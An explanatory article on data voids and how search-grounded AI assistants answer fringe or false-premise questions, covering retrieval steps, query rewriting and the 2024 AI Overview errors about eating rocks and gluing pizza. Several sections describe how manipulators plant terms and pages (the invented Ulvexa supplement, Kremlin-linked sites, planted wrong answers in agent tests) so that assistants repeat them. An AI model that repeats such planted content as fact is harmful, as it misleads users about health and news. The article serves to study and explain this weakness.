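# How search-grounded AI assistants answer fringe questions when reliable sources are scarce

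## What a data void is and how an assistant answers from search

A search-grounded assistant is an AI system that answers a question by searching the web and writing from the pages it finds. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro can all do this, and so does the AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows above its ordinary search results. Such a system's answers depend heavily on what other people have published. The web has plenty of competent pages on most subjects but almost none on some questions. For those questions, the closest match may be a satirical article, a forum post or a conspiracy site, and the assistant can repeat its content as fact, as AI Overviews did in 2024 when they recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza.

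A data void is a search query for which little or no credible content exists, so whatever does exist fills the results. The term predates AI assistants and comes from research on ordinary search engines.

### Origin and definition

In 2016 Michael Golebiewski, a project manager at Microsoft's search engine Bing, and danah boyd, of Microsoft Research and the research institute Data & Society, noticed a new kind of search manipulation. boyd recalls in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* that she was reading forums where people discussed how to capture search terms that hardly anyone used, while Golebiewski was watching conspiracy theorists, supplement sellers and hate groups develop the same techniques. Companies had long picked unusual brand names so that a search would lead to their own site. The manipulators instead surrounded a rare term with many pages and encouraged curious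 people to browse from one to another.

Golebiewski coined the term "data void", and *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, May 2018) defines it as search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". The paper starts from the fact that the web covers subjects very unevenly. A search for "basketball" has an almost endless supply of pages to draw on, while a random string of letters has none, and neither search does much harm. Problems arise in the many searches between these extremes, where a search engine finds some pages but few good ones.

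One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google each reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather, property and directory services generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone who wrote some new pages about the town and did a little search engine optimisation (adjusting pages so that they rank higher) could have reached that first page. The number of results is therefore a poor guide to whether a void exists. A better guide is how many of the results near the top a careful person would rely on, since fewer than 3% of Bing queries at the time led to a second page.

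Later researchers have broadened the definition. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counts a query as a data void when its results are scarce, unstable, or dominated by unreliable or irrelevant sites. Google has used separate warning banners for low-quality, low-relevance and rapidly changing results. It calls the problem an "information gap", and boyd attributes this choice to a reluctance to use a Microsoft employee's term. The low-quality case matters most for fringe questions, because an irrelevant page usually contains no claims about the question.

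*The spike and the long tail* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) treats a data void as filled once authoritative sources appear among the top results and Wikipedia carries the relevant information. This may take hours after a sudden news event. Other voids persist for years with few visitors and slowly collect bad material.

### The five kinds

The first report listed three types of data void. One, image searches for "CEO", involved no manipulator. These searches returned mostly white men because of who holds such jobs, how stock photo companies label their pictures and what people click on. Golebiewski and boyd (2019) published the second version, *Data Voids*, on 29 October. It listed five types, and later work has used those five.

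Breaking news creates a data void when many people suddenly search for a name that few had searched for before. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Before news organisations had published much, a loose network of people posted on Twitter and Reddit to link the town and the gunman to Antifa, the left-wing movement. According to the report excerpts in Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019), they chose those sites because search engines rank posts from them higher when no other material is available. Newsweek then ran a headline about the claim, but search pages cut off the words that attributed the claim to far-right media.

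With strategic new terms, manipulators spread a phrase of their own, build pages around it, and try to bring it into wider use, rather than waiting for an event. The standard example is "crisis actors", a label that conspiracy theorists applied to survivors and bereaved parents after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, which summarised the 2019 report, says that conspiracy forums coined the phrase. EC and colleagues trace it further back, to performers who played victims in emergency drills, so only the conspiratorial meaning may be new. Either way, the conspiratorial pages had years to accumulate before the phrase reached national news in 2018.

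Outdated terms leave a void because people keep searching for them after writers have stopped using them. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) takes the example of "social justice" from the report. Activists and institutions once produced most of the content around the term, but their opponents later supplied the newer pages, many of them about "social justice warriors". Search engines tend to favour newer pages.

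Fragmented concepts are cases where two phrases for the same thing lead to separate sets of pages. During the Vatican sexual misconduct scandal of summer 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" at first returned different clusters of results with different political slants. Like other data voids, these depend on the query rather than the subject, so two people can ask about the same event on the same day and only one of them may get bad sources.

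The remaining kind, problematic queries, have disturbing or loaded wording, such as "did the Holocaust happen?". Historians have written a great deal about the Holocaust, but far less that addresses that question in those words. Holocaust deniers have used that wording, so their pages matched the query well.

The boundaries between the five kinds are not firm. The 2018 report lists "black on white crime" as a problematic search term, while both EC and colleagues and Guerra and colleagues class it as a strategic new term. This matters little, since the five kinds are better understood as a list of ways good pages come to be missing than as a strict classification.

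### Obscure questions and fringe questions

A question can be obscure, fringe, or both, but much writing on data voids conflates the two properties. An obscure question is one that hardly anyone asks or writes about, whether or not it contains anything false. A fringe question builds on a claim outside accepted knowledge, such as a conspiracy theory or a rejected medical idea.

Questions about Harrold-Oklaunion are obscure but ordinary, as are questions about who represents many places in the US Congress. *Searching for Representation* (2021), an audit of Google searches for members of Congress, found misleading results that did not fit neatly into any of the five kinds. Many came from pages that listed only some representatives. A manual review found no sign that anyone had tried to suppress particular names, so obscurity alone was enough to produce bad results.

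The reverse case is a fringe claim that has become famous. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, CNN interviewed a survivor about the false accusation that he was a crisis actor. Searches for the phrase surged, and by the next morning several large news outlets were debunking the claim. EC and colleagues conclude that a person who searched for "crisis actor" at that point would almost certainly have seen accurate pages. They inferred this from the timing of news coverage, without access to the results people saw, but the inference is reasonable.

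*LLMs grooming or data voids?* audited how four chatbots handled claims from a network of Kremlin-linked websites. All the questions were fringe, but the audit deliberately varied how obscure they were. Some concerned broad claims that reputable outlets had already widely debunked. The obscure ones contained names, figures or places so specific that no one had yet debunked the claims. The paper also argues that the data void idea, first applied to search engines, also applies to chatbots that search the web, because a model with no authoritative page to draw on uses whatever is available.

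The hardest questions for an assistant have both properties. Robertson and colleagues give the example of "vril lizards droning process", a query about a theory involving mythical parasitic lizards. Google returned sites that support the theory, and almost nobody except its followers has any reason to write about it.

A false premise, something untrue that a question takes for granted, need not look like a fringe belief either. Guerra and colleagues imagine a parent who asks whether a supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe for a child. The question sounds sensible, but Ulvexa is a hoax, and the only pages about it come from the person who made it up.

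### From question to answer

Search-grounded assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method that fetches documents and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) calls the web version "generative search" and describes it as a special case of RAG that combines information from many sources instead of only displaying ranked links. Companies divide the process differently in their documentation, but it can be described in seven steps.

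The system first has to determine whether to search or to answer from what the model learned in training. According to Google's developer documentation, Gemini analyses the prompt and determines whether a search could improve the answer. Anthropic's developer documentation page, *web search tool*, says that Claude also makes this choice itself. An earlier version of the Gemini feature let developers set a threshold between 0 and 1, with 0.3 as the default. The system always searched at 0 and never searched at 1. Guerra and colleagues expect questions about data voids to trigger a search especially often, since the training data is unlikely to cover them. If they are right, assistants are most likely to search in some of the cases where the web has the least useful information.

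Next the model writes the search queries, which can differ from the person's own words. In Google's worked example, the question "Who won the euro 2024?" becomes the query "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". The model often writes several queries at once, which Google calls query fan-out. For example, a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds might produce one query about herbicides, another about removing weeds without chemicals, and a third about prevention. Because a data void is specific to a query, this step can lead the assistant into a void or away from one.

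The search system then fetches pages that match. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, a page can appear as a supporting link in an AI Overview if Google has indexed it and can show it in ordinary search with a snippet (the short extract under a link). Google sets no other technical requirements, so a joke or a forum post can qualify as easily as a medical guideline.

The fourth step is ranking, which decides which of the matching pages count. A contest from 2004 suggests what happens when there is nothing substantial to rank. The company DarkBlue invented the phrase "nigritude ultramarine", which appeared nowhere on the web, and offered prizes to whoever could get a page to the top of Google for it. According to Nieman Lab, the blogger Anil Dash beat the professionals with a single post, because his blog already had a good standing with Google and many of his readers linked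 to the post. Neither standing nor links depend directly on whether a page is true. Assistants add their own selection on top of the search engine's, and the results differ even within one company. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared the sources that Google Search, Gemini and AI Overviews returned, and found that the two AI products resembled each other less than either resembled ordinary search.

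Fifth, the system passes text from the selected pages to the model, though this may be only part of what the search returned. In newer versions of the tool, Anthropic lets Claude write and run code that filters the results before they enter the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. This filtering keeps what appears relevant to the question, but it could presumably also drop details a human reader would use to recognize what sort of page it is, such as a site's description of itself as satire. Some assistants then search again, several times if necessary.

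The model then writes the answer and attaches its citations. In Google's example, an annotation links the statement that Spain beat England 2–1 to an Al Jazeera page. The annotation records the page's address and title and where the supported text begins and ends, but it has no field for how reliable the page is or whether any other page agrees. A reader can use it to check claim fidelity, meaning whether the cited pages support the statements in the answer, but an answer can be entirely faithful to a page that is wrong. Guerra and colleagues distinguish four possible outcomes for a page at this stage. It is "cited" if the answer contains both its content and a link to it, "used" if the answer contains only its content, "listed" if it contains only the link, and "absent" if it contains neither.

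The last step is deciding whether to show the answer. Google can leave out an AI Overview and show only the ordinary results. *The AI Slop Loop*, by the newsletter author lilyraynyc, reports that Google told the BBC it was working to keep AI Overviews from appearing for data voids. A chatbot has no list of results to fall back on, so its equivalent is to reply that the evidence is too weak to answer.

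### A list of results and a written answer

Search engines led people into data voids long before any of these steps existed. With an assistant, however, the software looks over the results instead of the user. A person with a list of links sees the site names, the mixture of blogs and fringe forums, and the lack of any newspaper, university or public body. Guerra and colleagues argue that a written answer hides these signals, which makes data voids more dangerous in assistants than in search engines. In their Ulvexa example, the parent receives a confident paragraph with a handful of citations, and nothing in its form shows that one person wrote every cited page. The citations may even make matters worse, because several links look like several independent sources.

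The argument is plausible, but Guerra and colleagues did not test it by comparing readers of the two formats, and it may overstate how much a list of links helps. The warning signs on a results page help only readers who know what a normal one looks like, and people do not examine search results very closely. EC and colleagues cite earlier research which found that most users assume a highly ranked result is credible. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015, wrote in his manifesto that he had typed "black on white crime" into Google and that the first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens. He had an ordinary list of links in front of him, and he believed what he found there.

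Conventional search has weaknesses too. boyd recalls that search engines at the time never told people when there was too little information on a subject, because their designers had built them to always return something. An assistant that has the text of the pages can in principle compare them and flag problems, for instance by noting that only one source makes a claim. If the assistant includes such a note, it could alert a reader who would not have noticed that ten links all led back to the same author.

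## How the wording of a question decides which pages are found

A query can lead into a data void because of its wording, even when its subject is well covered. Nutrition is one of the best-covered subjects on the web, and a question about salt or fibre finds plenty of advice from hospitals, health ministries and newspapers. In May 2024, however, the question "How many rocks should I eat?" led into a data void. Google (2024) explained afterwards that practically no one had asked this before screenshots of the AI Overview went viral, and that few pages discuss it seriously. One of the pages that addressed it was satire. A parent whose child had swallowed gravel would have worded the query differently and would probably have reached medical pages, since doctors do write about swallowed objects.

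A data void can form around a name even when the wider subject is heavily reported. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, describes how Russian state media invented a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen and claimed that a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih had killed him in January 2025. Before then, the only Jepp Hansen on the web was an obscure 19th-century Danish American immigrant. The false story came to dominate search results for the name, and several chatbots repeated it as fact. When analysts at NewsGuard, where Sadeghi works, asked the leading chatbots about the massacre at Bucha, an event in the same war that newspapers had covered in many languages, all except DeepSeek answered accurately. NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites and offers AI developers data on false claims, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

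### Why experts and believers write different pages

Experts rarely have a reason to use the vocabulary of people who are wrong about their subject. A gastroenterologist writes about "foreign body ingestion" for colleagues and about swallowed coins for parents. She is unlikely to write a page about eating rocks, because she may never have heard the question and would probably think it too silly to deserve a page if she had. Comedians and people who believe in eating rocks do have a reason to write one.

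Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, a set of experiments published in Nature, describe how searching for a false news story can lead to unreliable pages. Such stories often cover topics that mainstream outlets ignore, or frame familiar topics in unfamiliar ways. Fact-checkers never examine most of them and may take days or weeks to check the rest. Low-quality sites copy one another's stories, so the same phrase soon appears on many pages that seem to confirm each other. Some publishers deliberately repeat a distinctive phrase and encourage readers to search for it.

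Guerra and colleagues call this last technique priming. In their invented Ulvexa case, someone might post in a parents' forum that nothing else had helped their child and urge others to look the supplement up. A parent who then searches for the name feels they are researching independently, but the search term came from the seller. A parent who asked "What supplements are safe for my kids?" would probably never come across the void, so Guerra and colleagues tested only prompts that contained the planted terms.

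### What happened when people searched for false news

Aslett and colleagues measured how searching affects people's beliefs. In five experiments between late 2019 and late 2021, people in the United States read popular news articles and rated each as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as correct.

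In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before rating an article. This raised the probability that someone would rate a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%. In the second experiment, each person rated an article before and after searching, and the increase was 7.1 points. Among those who had correctly rated a false article as false, 17.6% changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed a false article changed their answer to false.

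These articles were at most two days old, so good pages might not have existed yet. The researchers therefore gave the same articles to new participants three to six months later, and searching still raised belief by 6.6 points. A fourth experiment, in June 2020, used only articles about COVID-19, which reliable outlets were covering constantly, and searching raised belief by 6.7 points. The abundance of good reporting on COVID-19 evidently did not protect people who were checking a particular false story about it.

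In the fifth experiment, participants searched with Google while a browser plug-in recorded their queries and the top ten results. Belief in false articles rose by 10.7 points. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one site that NewsGuard rated as unreliable, compared with 15% for true articles. The increase in belief was concentrated among people who got poor results. Those who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched. The researchers did not assign results at random, so this comparison cannot prove that the bad results caused the belief. For example, people with weaker digital skills were more likely to get bad results, and they may also be easier to persuade.

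About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address. When people copied these from a false article, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% for other queries. Part of that gap exists because a copied headline will find the article it came from. With the original article removed from the results, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included "engineered", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches that contained "famine" without "engineered" in front of it did. Reliable sources reported plenty about famine but were unlikely to call it "engineered", so adding that word brought up a different set of pages.

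The effect on belief calls for some caution because the fact-checkers agreed with one another only moderately. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose verdict would have stood even if one fact-checker had changed their mind, the effect pointed in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in some of the experiments. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite result. After 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet, the average credibility they gave the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. The study compared the same people before and after searching, without the randomised groups that Aslett and colleagues used in two of their experiments, but it shows that searching does not always increase belief in misleading content.

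Aslett and colleagues tested people who used ordinary search, not AI assistants, so their figures for belief do not apply to assistants' written answers. Their findings about queries are more relevant, because an assistant searches much the same web and would probably get much the same pages if it sent a false headline to a search engine. Whether this happens depends on which words the assistant searches for and how the system matches pages.

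### Matching words and matching meaning

The older way to find pages is keyword matching. The system gives a page points for each query word it contains, and rarer words are worth more. In the simplest version, a word that appears on n of the N pages in an index has a weight of ln(N/n). Suppose an index holds ten billion pages. A word found on one page in a hundred, as "safe" or "child" might be, has a weight of about 4.6. A word found on only ten pages, such as "Ulvexa", has a weight of about 20.7. A page that mentions Ulvexa therefore ranks above an excellent page on child safety that matches three of the common words, whose weights total about 13.8. Practical formulas such as BM25 also adjust for repeated words and page length, but rare words still count the most.

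Keyword matching leads a person out of a void if they happen to use the words that experts use. If the query contains the fringe term, the system ranks pages with that term higher, which carries the query's premise into the results. But keyword matching ignores what a page says about the term, so a debunking article that quotes the phrase can score as well as a page that promotes it. This is why the void around "crisis actors" could close so quickly once newspapers began to print the words.

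The other method matches by meaning. A model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The system then fetches the pages whose lists are closest to the query's. Many systems combine the two methods, which the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) calls hybrid retrieval. Embeddings can find useful pages in some voids where keyword matching cannot. A question about eating rocks could lead to a medical page about pica, the habit of eating things that are not food, even if the page never uses the word "rocks". But a joke article about eating rocks is even closer in meaning to the question, so the method can add better pages without removing the bad one.

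Embeddings are also poor at telling a claim from its denial, which matters because a person whose question contains a false premise most needs the page that contradicts it. "This supplement cures autism" and "this supplement does not cure autism" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be almost the same. Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Negation is Not Semantic*. They built a system to find biomedical evidence for and against a claim, and developed it on SciFact, a dataset for checking scientific claims. Their elaborate embedding-based strategies scored 0.023 at finding contradicting evidence, where 1 means that the right document always comes first. A system that always ranked the right document about 43rd would get the same score. A design built on BM25 scored 0.750 for contradicting evidence and 0.810 for supporting evidence.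 These results come from one team's designs in one field, and filtering the embeddings did improve the search for contradicting evidence, but it made the search for supporting evidence worse.

False claims can also mislead a retrieval system by mentioning irrelevant people, places or things, which draw the search away from the right documents. *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities* (2021) tested a system based on BERT, an early language model, and found that false claims contained these distractions more often than true ones. The system also made more mistakes when looking for evidence against false claims than for evidence supporting true ones. Extra training on synthetic false claims improved the results, so at least part of the problem comes from the training data.

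### The assistant's own queries

Participants in the Nature experiments chose their own search terms, but an assistant usually chooses them for the user. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that one ChatGPT model searched for the user's exact words in 5.5% of runs and that two later models never did. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the search queries had fewer than 15. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok.

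Rewriting a question before searching can help the model find reliable pages if it replaces fringe terms with ordinary ones. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, earlier work found that rewriting helps most when questions and evidence are least alike. This is true of many fringe questions, if good evidence exists under another name.

Much of a search query's wording depends on what the developers tell the model to do. *KnowGPO* (2026), a paper on training search agents, tells the model to use generalised keywords and queries of no more than 15 characters. "Engineered famine" has 17 characters, including the space, so a model following these instructions would have to drop the loaded adjective and search for something like "famine 2021". *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark for multi-turn conversations, instead tells the model to stay as close as possible to the user's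 wording, introduce no new terms and return a question unchanged if it is already clear. "How many rocks should I eat?" is already clear, so it would go to the search system word for word. Both sets of instructions come from research prompts, and commercial assistants may use different ones.

General keywords cannot help much with an invented name. A model can shorten the parent's question to "Ulvexa safety", but if it drops "Ulvexa", it is no longer searching for what the parent asked about. The best it can do is also run a second, broader query about supplements for children.

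Some systems use a technique called HyDE, in which a model writes a made-up answer and the system searches for pages that resemble it. The technique is based on the idea that the page someone needs looks more like an answer than like a question. When the question contains a false premise, the results presumably depend on what the model writes. An invented answer warning that rocks can break teeth and block the gut would move the search towards medical pages, while one recommending a daily portion would move it towards pages that give the same harmful advice. Query2Doc, a related method that *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) tested, adds the invented passage to the original query instead of replacing the query, so the fringe words remain in the search whatever the model writes.

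An assistant that searches repeatedly has more chances to find reliable pages, but also more chances to find further fringe ones. Amani and colleagues found that later queries pick up terms from the conversation and from pages the assistant has already retrieved, so a conspiracy site found in the first search could supply terms for the second. For the simplest questions, there may be no second search. The ChatGPT "thinking" model in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* averaged 11.8 queries per run, but it went back to search again in only 10.8% of factual lookups, compared with 87.6% of runs in which it had to synthesise information. The question about rocks looks like a factual lookup. The study also did not establish that further searches led to better pages.

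Rewriting can also change the language of a search. The same study found that two recent ChatGPT models used only English queries to answer roughly two thirds of Chinese questions. Searching in English may help where reliable pages are scarce in the user's language. Sadeghi points to tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Kremlin-linked pages in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. But when only local newspapers cover a matter, an English query could create a void that the original wording would not.

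*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether a false idea in the prompt carries over into the search. The researchers built small collections of documents with equal support for a right and a wrong answer, each with its own vocabulary, and planted the wrong answer before the agent began to search. Accuracy fell by up to 43.5 percentage points, though the drop varied widely. The planted wording seemed to reappear in the agents' queries, but because the search tool matched those words, the researchers could not tell whether an agent preferred evidence that agreed with the planted answer or was just repeating terms it had seen. They also told agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, but agents that opened such evidence more often did not necessarily answer more accurately.

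A user's choice of words seems to affect which pages are found more than their attitude does. Guerra and colleagues found no large difference between skeptical, neutral and excited prompts about planted content, but using more of the attacker's keywords could make that content appear more often. This makes sense because "I doubt it, but does Ulvexa work?" and "Does Ulvexa really work?!" probably become the same search query. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found, using controlled evidence, that phrasing can still affect the answer after retrieval.

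### How a joke page comes first

Once the system has its candidate pages, it has to rank them. A small invented example shows why a system that values credibility can still put a joke at the top. Suppose each page receives

score = a × relevance + b × credibility

where relevance and credibility both run from 0 to 1, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. Search engines combine many more signals than this, and all the numbers here are made up.

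| Question | Page | Relevance | Credibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much fibre should I eat? | Health service guideline | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| How much fibre should I eat? | Joke about eating haystacks | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| How many rocks should I eat? | Joke about eating rocks | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| How many rocks should I eat? | Museum guide to identifying rocks | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

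Besides the two pages in the table, the question about fibre has eighteen candidates from hospitals, universities and newspapers, which score between 0.70 and 0.90. The guideline ranks first of the twenty and the haystack joke ranks last, where hardly anyone will see it. The question about rocks has only two candidates. The joke still scores 0.61, but that is now enough for first place because a ranking orders pages without requiring a minimum score.

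Giving credibility more weight would change the order. With a and b both at 0.5, the museum guide scores 0.55 and the joke 0.525. The museum guide is trustworthy but contains nothing about eating rocks, so an assistant that relied on it would have no answer. If the joke were the only candidate, it would rank first whatever the weights. A minimum credibility threshold, applied separately from the ranking, could exclude it.

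### Questions with no pages behind them

At least one page matched the rocks question, but in April 2025 people discovered that AI Overviews would also explain sayings that had no source. They typed an invented phrase into Google, added the word "meaning", and got a confident explanation. The best-known example, which Greg Jenner posted on Bluesky, was "you can't lick a badger twice". The AI Overview said it meant that you can't trick the same person twice. The programmer Simon Willison made up "a swan won't prevent a hurricane", and the AI Overview said it was about how the well-intentioned cannot stop a destructive event.

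The false premise in these searches is easy to miss because it is unstated. Adding "meaning" to a phrase implies that the phrase is an established saying. The AI Overview interpreted the words as if this were true, which is reasonable for an unfamiliar saying but misleading when no such saying exists.

In a reply to Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025), Google said that when people make nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited content available, and that an AI Overview sometimes appears to provide helpful context. Google said these overviews are designed to show information backed by top web results, and that it had introduced improvements to keep them from appearing on data voids.

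This reply fits the rocks question better than the badger question. Android Authority tried its own phrases and noticed that the results page reported no matches for the exact wording, right beside the explanation. The system explained the saying despite this clear sign that it did not exist. A citation did not guarantee support either. When Straight Arrow News tried "milk the thunder meaning" for *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*, the overview cited a page on English phrases that never mentions it. The page does explain "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk", so the search had apparently matched each half of the phrase to a real idiom. A later search for the same words produced entirely different sources.

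Small changes in wording could also determine whether an AI Overview appeared. PC Gamer's *AI Overview is still 'yes, and'-ing completely made up idioms* reports that its writer asked about "Never send an AI to do a human's job" and was told that no AI Overview was available, while a colleague received an explanation that mentioned The Matrix. The writer did get an overview after changing the phrase to "a man's job", but not with "a woman's job". Whatever restrictions Google had added did not reliably identify this kind of question.

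The behaviour continued into 2026. PC Gamer's *Google's AI overview search results are so dumb* describes a search early that year for the slogan of a forum its writer remembered from his teens, "Grimmest and Most Frostbitten Kvlt of Fool's Gold". The AI Overview explained it in terms of iron pyrite and the game World of Warcraft. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* reports that AI Overviews often appear when Google can match no specific page to a query, and its writer believed that this had been going on for a while. These individual searches don't show how common the problem is. Search Engine Roundtable's example shows a more sensible response to a random string of letters, in which the overview suggests that the query may be a typo and asks what the person meant. A fluent invented saying could easily get past such a check because it doesn't look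 like a typo.

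## How satire and forum jokes became answers in Google's AI Overviews in 2024

Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within days people were sharing screenshots of wrong answers, including two that became famous. One recommended eating a small rock every day, and the other recommended putting glue in pizza sauce. Both were based on jokes, but only the rocks answer came from a clear data void, since almost nobody has written seriously about how many rocks to eat. Plenty of people have written about how to make pizza, so in the glue case the system had good sources and used a bad one.

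### From The Onion to a fracking company

The rocks answer began with a 2021 headline in the satirical newspaper The Onion, as The A.V. Club's *Google's AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* points out. The Onion's article imitates a news report about geologists at UC Berkeley who recommend eating at least one small rock per day. It quotes a Dr. Joseph Granger, who says a serving can be anything from a handful of dust to a five-pound cobblestone and suggests hiding the rocks in peanut butter or ice cream. The article ends with people in hospital after trying to eat boulders.

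The same year, ResFrac, which makes software for simulating hydraulic fracturing, posted the text on its website. The Onion had illustrated the article with a photo of a geophysicist who advises the company. ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) linked to the full article, but its text did not mention The Onion or satire until May 2024, when the company added a note welcoming "our AI visitors".

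This republication removed the newspaper's name, the clearest sign that the article was a joke. Emily Bender argues in *Information is Relational* (2024) that a satirical site works as satire only because its readers know what it is. Visitors to ResFrac's site in 2021 probably got the joke anyway, because fracking companies don't normally give dietary advice. Software that judges a page by its subject and publisher could easily take the article seriously, because it is about rocks and the company knows a lot about them.

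The AI Overview then removed most of the remaining signs of satire. Gruber (2024) recorded its answer to "how many rocks should i eat", which attributed the advice to UC Berkeley geologists and described rocks as containing minerals and vitamins important for digestion. It omitted the cobblestone, the ice cream and the boulders. A summary normally keeps the main claim and drops the colourful details, but in satire the main claim is false and those details show that it is a joke.

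The answer's second sentence, which gets less attention, warned that some people advise against eating pebbles regularly because they can get stuck in the large intestine. ResFrac's text contains no such warning, so it must have come from another page or from the model's training. Either way, the correct information was available, but the AI Overview presented it as a dissenting opinion.

AI Overviews recommended eating rocks more than once. In Platformer's *Google's AI search setback*, the reporter got a recommendation of one to three rocks per day. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) quotes another version, in which "the right rocks" were good for people's health. Ordinary search had trouble with the question too. According to Defector, Google showed ResFrac's page as the first result for questions about eating rocks.

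Other satire appeared in AI Overviews, and not always because reliable sources were scarce. Bender gives the example of a search for "mt rainier eruption prediction". The AI Overview cited a study by Washington state geologists that found the volcano was unlikely to erupt during most people's lifetimes, "with the possible exception of the very end". The study was a joke from The Needling, a satirical paper in the area. The AI Overview included the punchline but presented it as a research finding. Geologists have published a great deal about Mount Rainier, so serious sources were available.

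### A joke among sensible answers

The glue answer was a response to the search "cheese not sticking to pizza". According to Futurism, the AI Overview first suggested mixing cheese into the sauce, then adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to make the sauce tackier.

404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced the glue to an 11-year-old Reddit comment by a user named Fucksmith. The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* quoted more of the comment, in which Fucksmith wrote that the glue would add "a little unique flavor" and that they preferred Elmer's school glue. The AI Overview left out both remarks and, as with the rocks, kept the part that looked most like advice.

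The top comment in the same Reddit thread, as excerpted on downes.ca, was a better answer, "Too much sauce, bro". Reddit's users had already put a sensible diagnosis above the joke, and cooking sites offer many other sensible diagnoses. The glue comment should have ranked near the bottom, like the haystack joke in the invented fibre example.

Google has not explained exactly why its system used the forum post. Chirag Shah, a search researcher at the University of Washington, suggests in MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong* that the post probably looked relevant to the question. The thread was about the same problem the user had searched for, so it would probably have scored high on relevance. "Just because it's relevant doesn't mean it's right," Shah says, and the part of the system that writes the answer does not check whether it is right.

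Such a mistake is more likely to matter in an AI Overview because the overview combines several pages, so a joke can be included without ranking first. If the model reads the page containing the joke, a line from it can appear beside good advice from other pages. WashU (2026), an audit of 55,393 Google searches by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, found that an average AI Overview cited about eight sources.

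404 Media attributes the glue answer to Google's agreement to pay Reddit $60 million a year for its data. The agreement may have encouraged Google to use Reddit more, but the comment could have reached the AI Overview without it, because Google's search engine had covered public Reddit threads for years. The Decoder reports that material reposted on Reddit sometimes appears in Google above the original. A reader or program that finds the copy first may never see where it came from, as happened with ResFrac.

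Gizmodo's *Google Explains Why It Suggested Adding Glue to Your Pizza* attributed the answers about eating rocks and putting glue on pizza to data voids. A few good pages about why people should not eat rocks might have fixed the first answer, but more good pages about pizza would probably have done little for the second.

### Google's explanation and its fixes

On 30 May 2024 Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, published Google's account of the errors. She wrote that AI Overviews generally do not make things up as other language models might, because they rely on top web results. She gave three usual causes of errors: the system misunderstands the query, it misreads the language on a page, or the web has little good information. She used the rocks answer as her example of a data void. She discussed the glue answer separately, as a case of sarcastic or "troll-y" forum content.

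Reid gave no example of a misread page, but MIT Technology Review reported one. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked Google how many Muslim presidents the United States had had. The AI Overview answered that there had been one, Barack Obama. It based this on an academic book chapter whose title was a question about whether Obama was America's first Muslim president. The source was respectable, but Mitchell said the system took it to mean the exact opposite of what it meant.

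Reid also said that a very large number of the circulating screenshots were fake. Some appeared to show dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, or depression, and she said those AI Overviews had never appeared. Outsiders cannot check this because Google does not publish a record of its answers. But the fakes do not cast doubt on the two famous cases, since Reid acknowledged both in her post.

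Reid said that Google had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. That figure does not measure accuracy, because a violation means content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules, and most wrong answers are none of these. MIT Technology Review mentions an AI Overview with the claim that Andrew Johnson, the US president who died in 1875, earned university degrees between 1947 and 2012, an error that presumably breaks no policy. On accuracy, Reid said only that AI Overviews were on par with featured snippets, the passages that Google copies from a page and displays above its results, and she gave no number for either.

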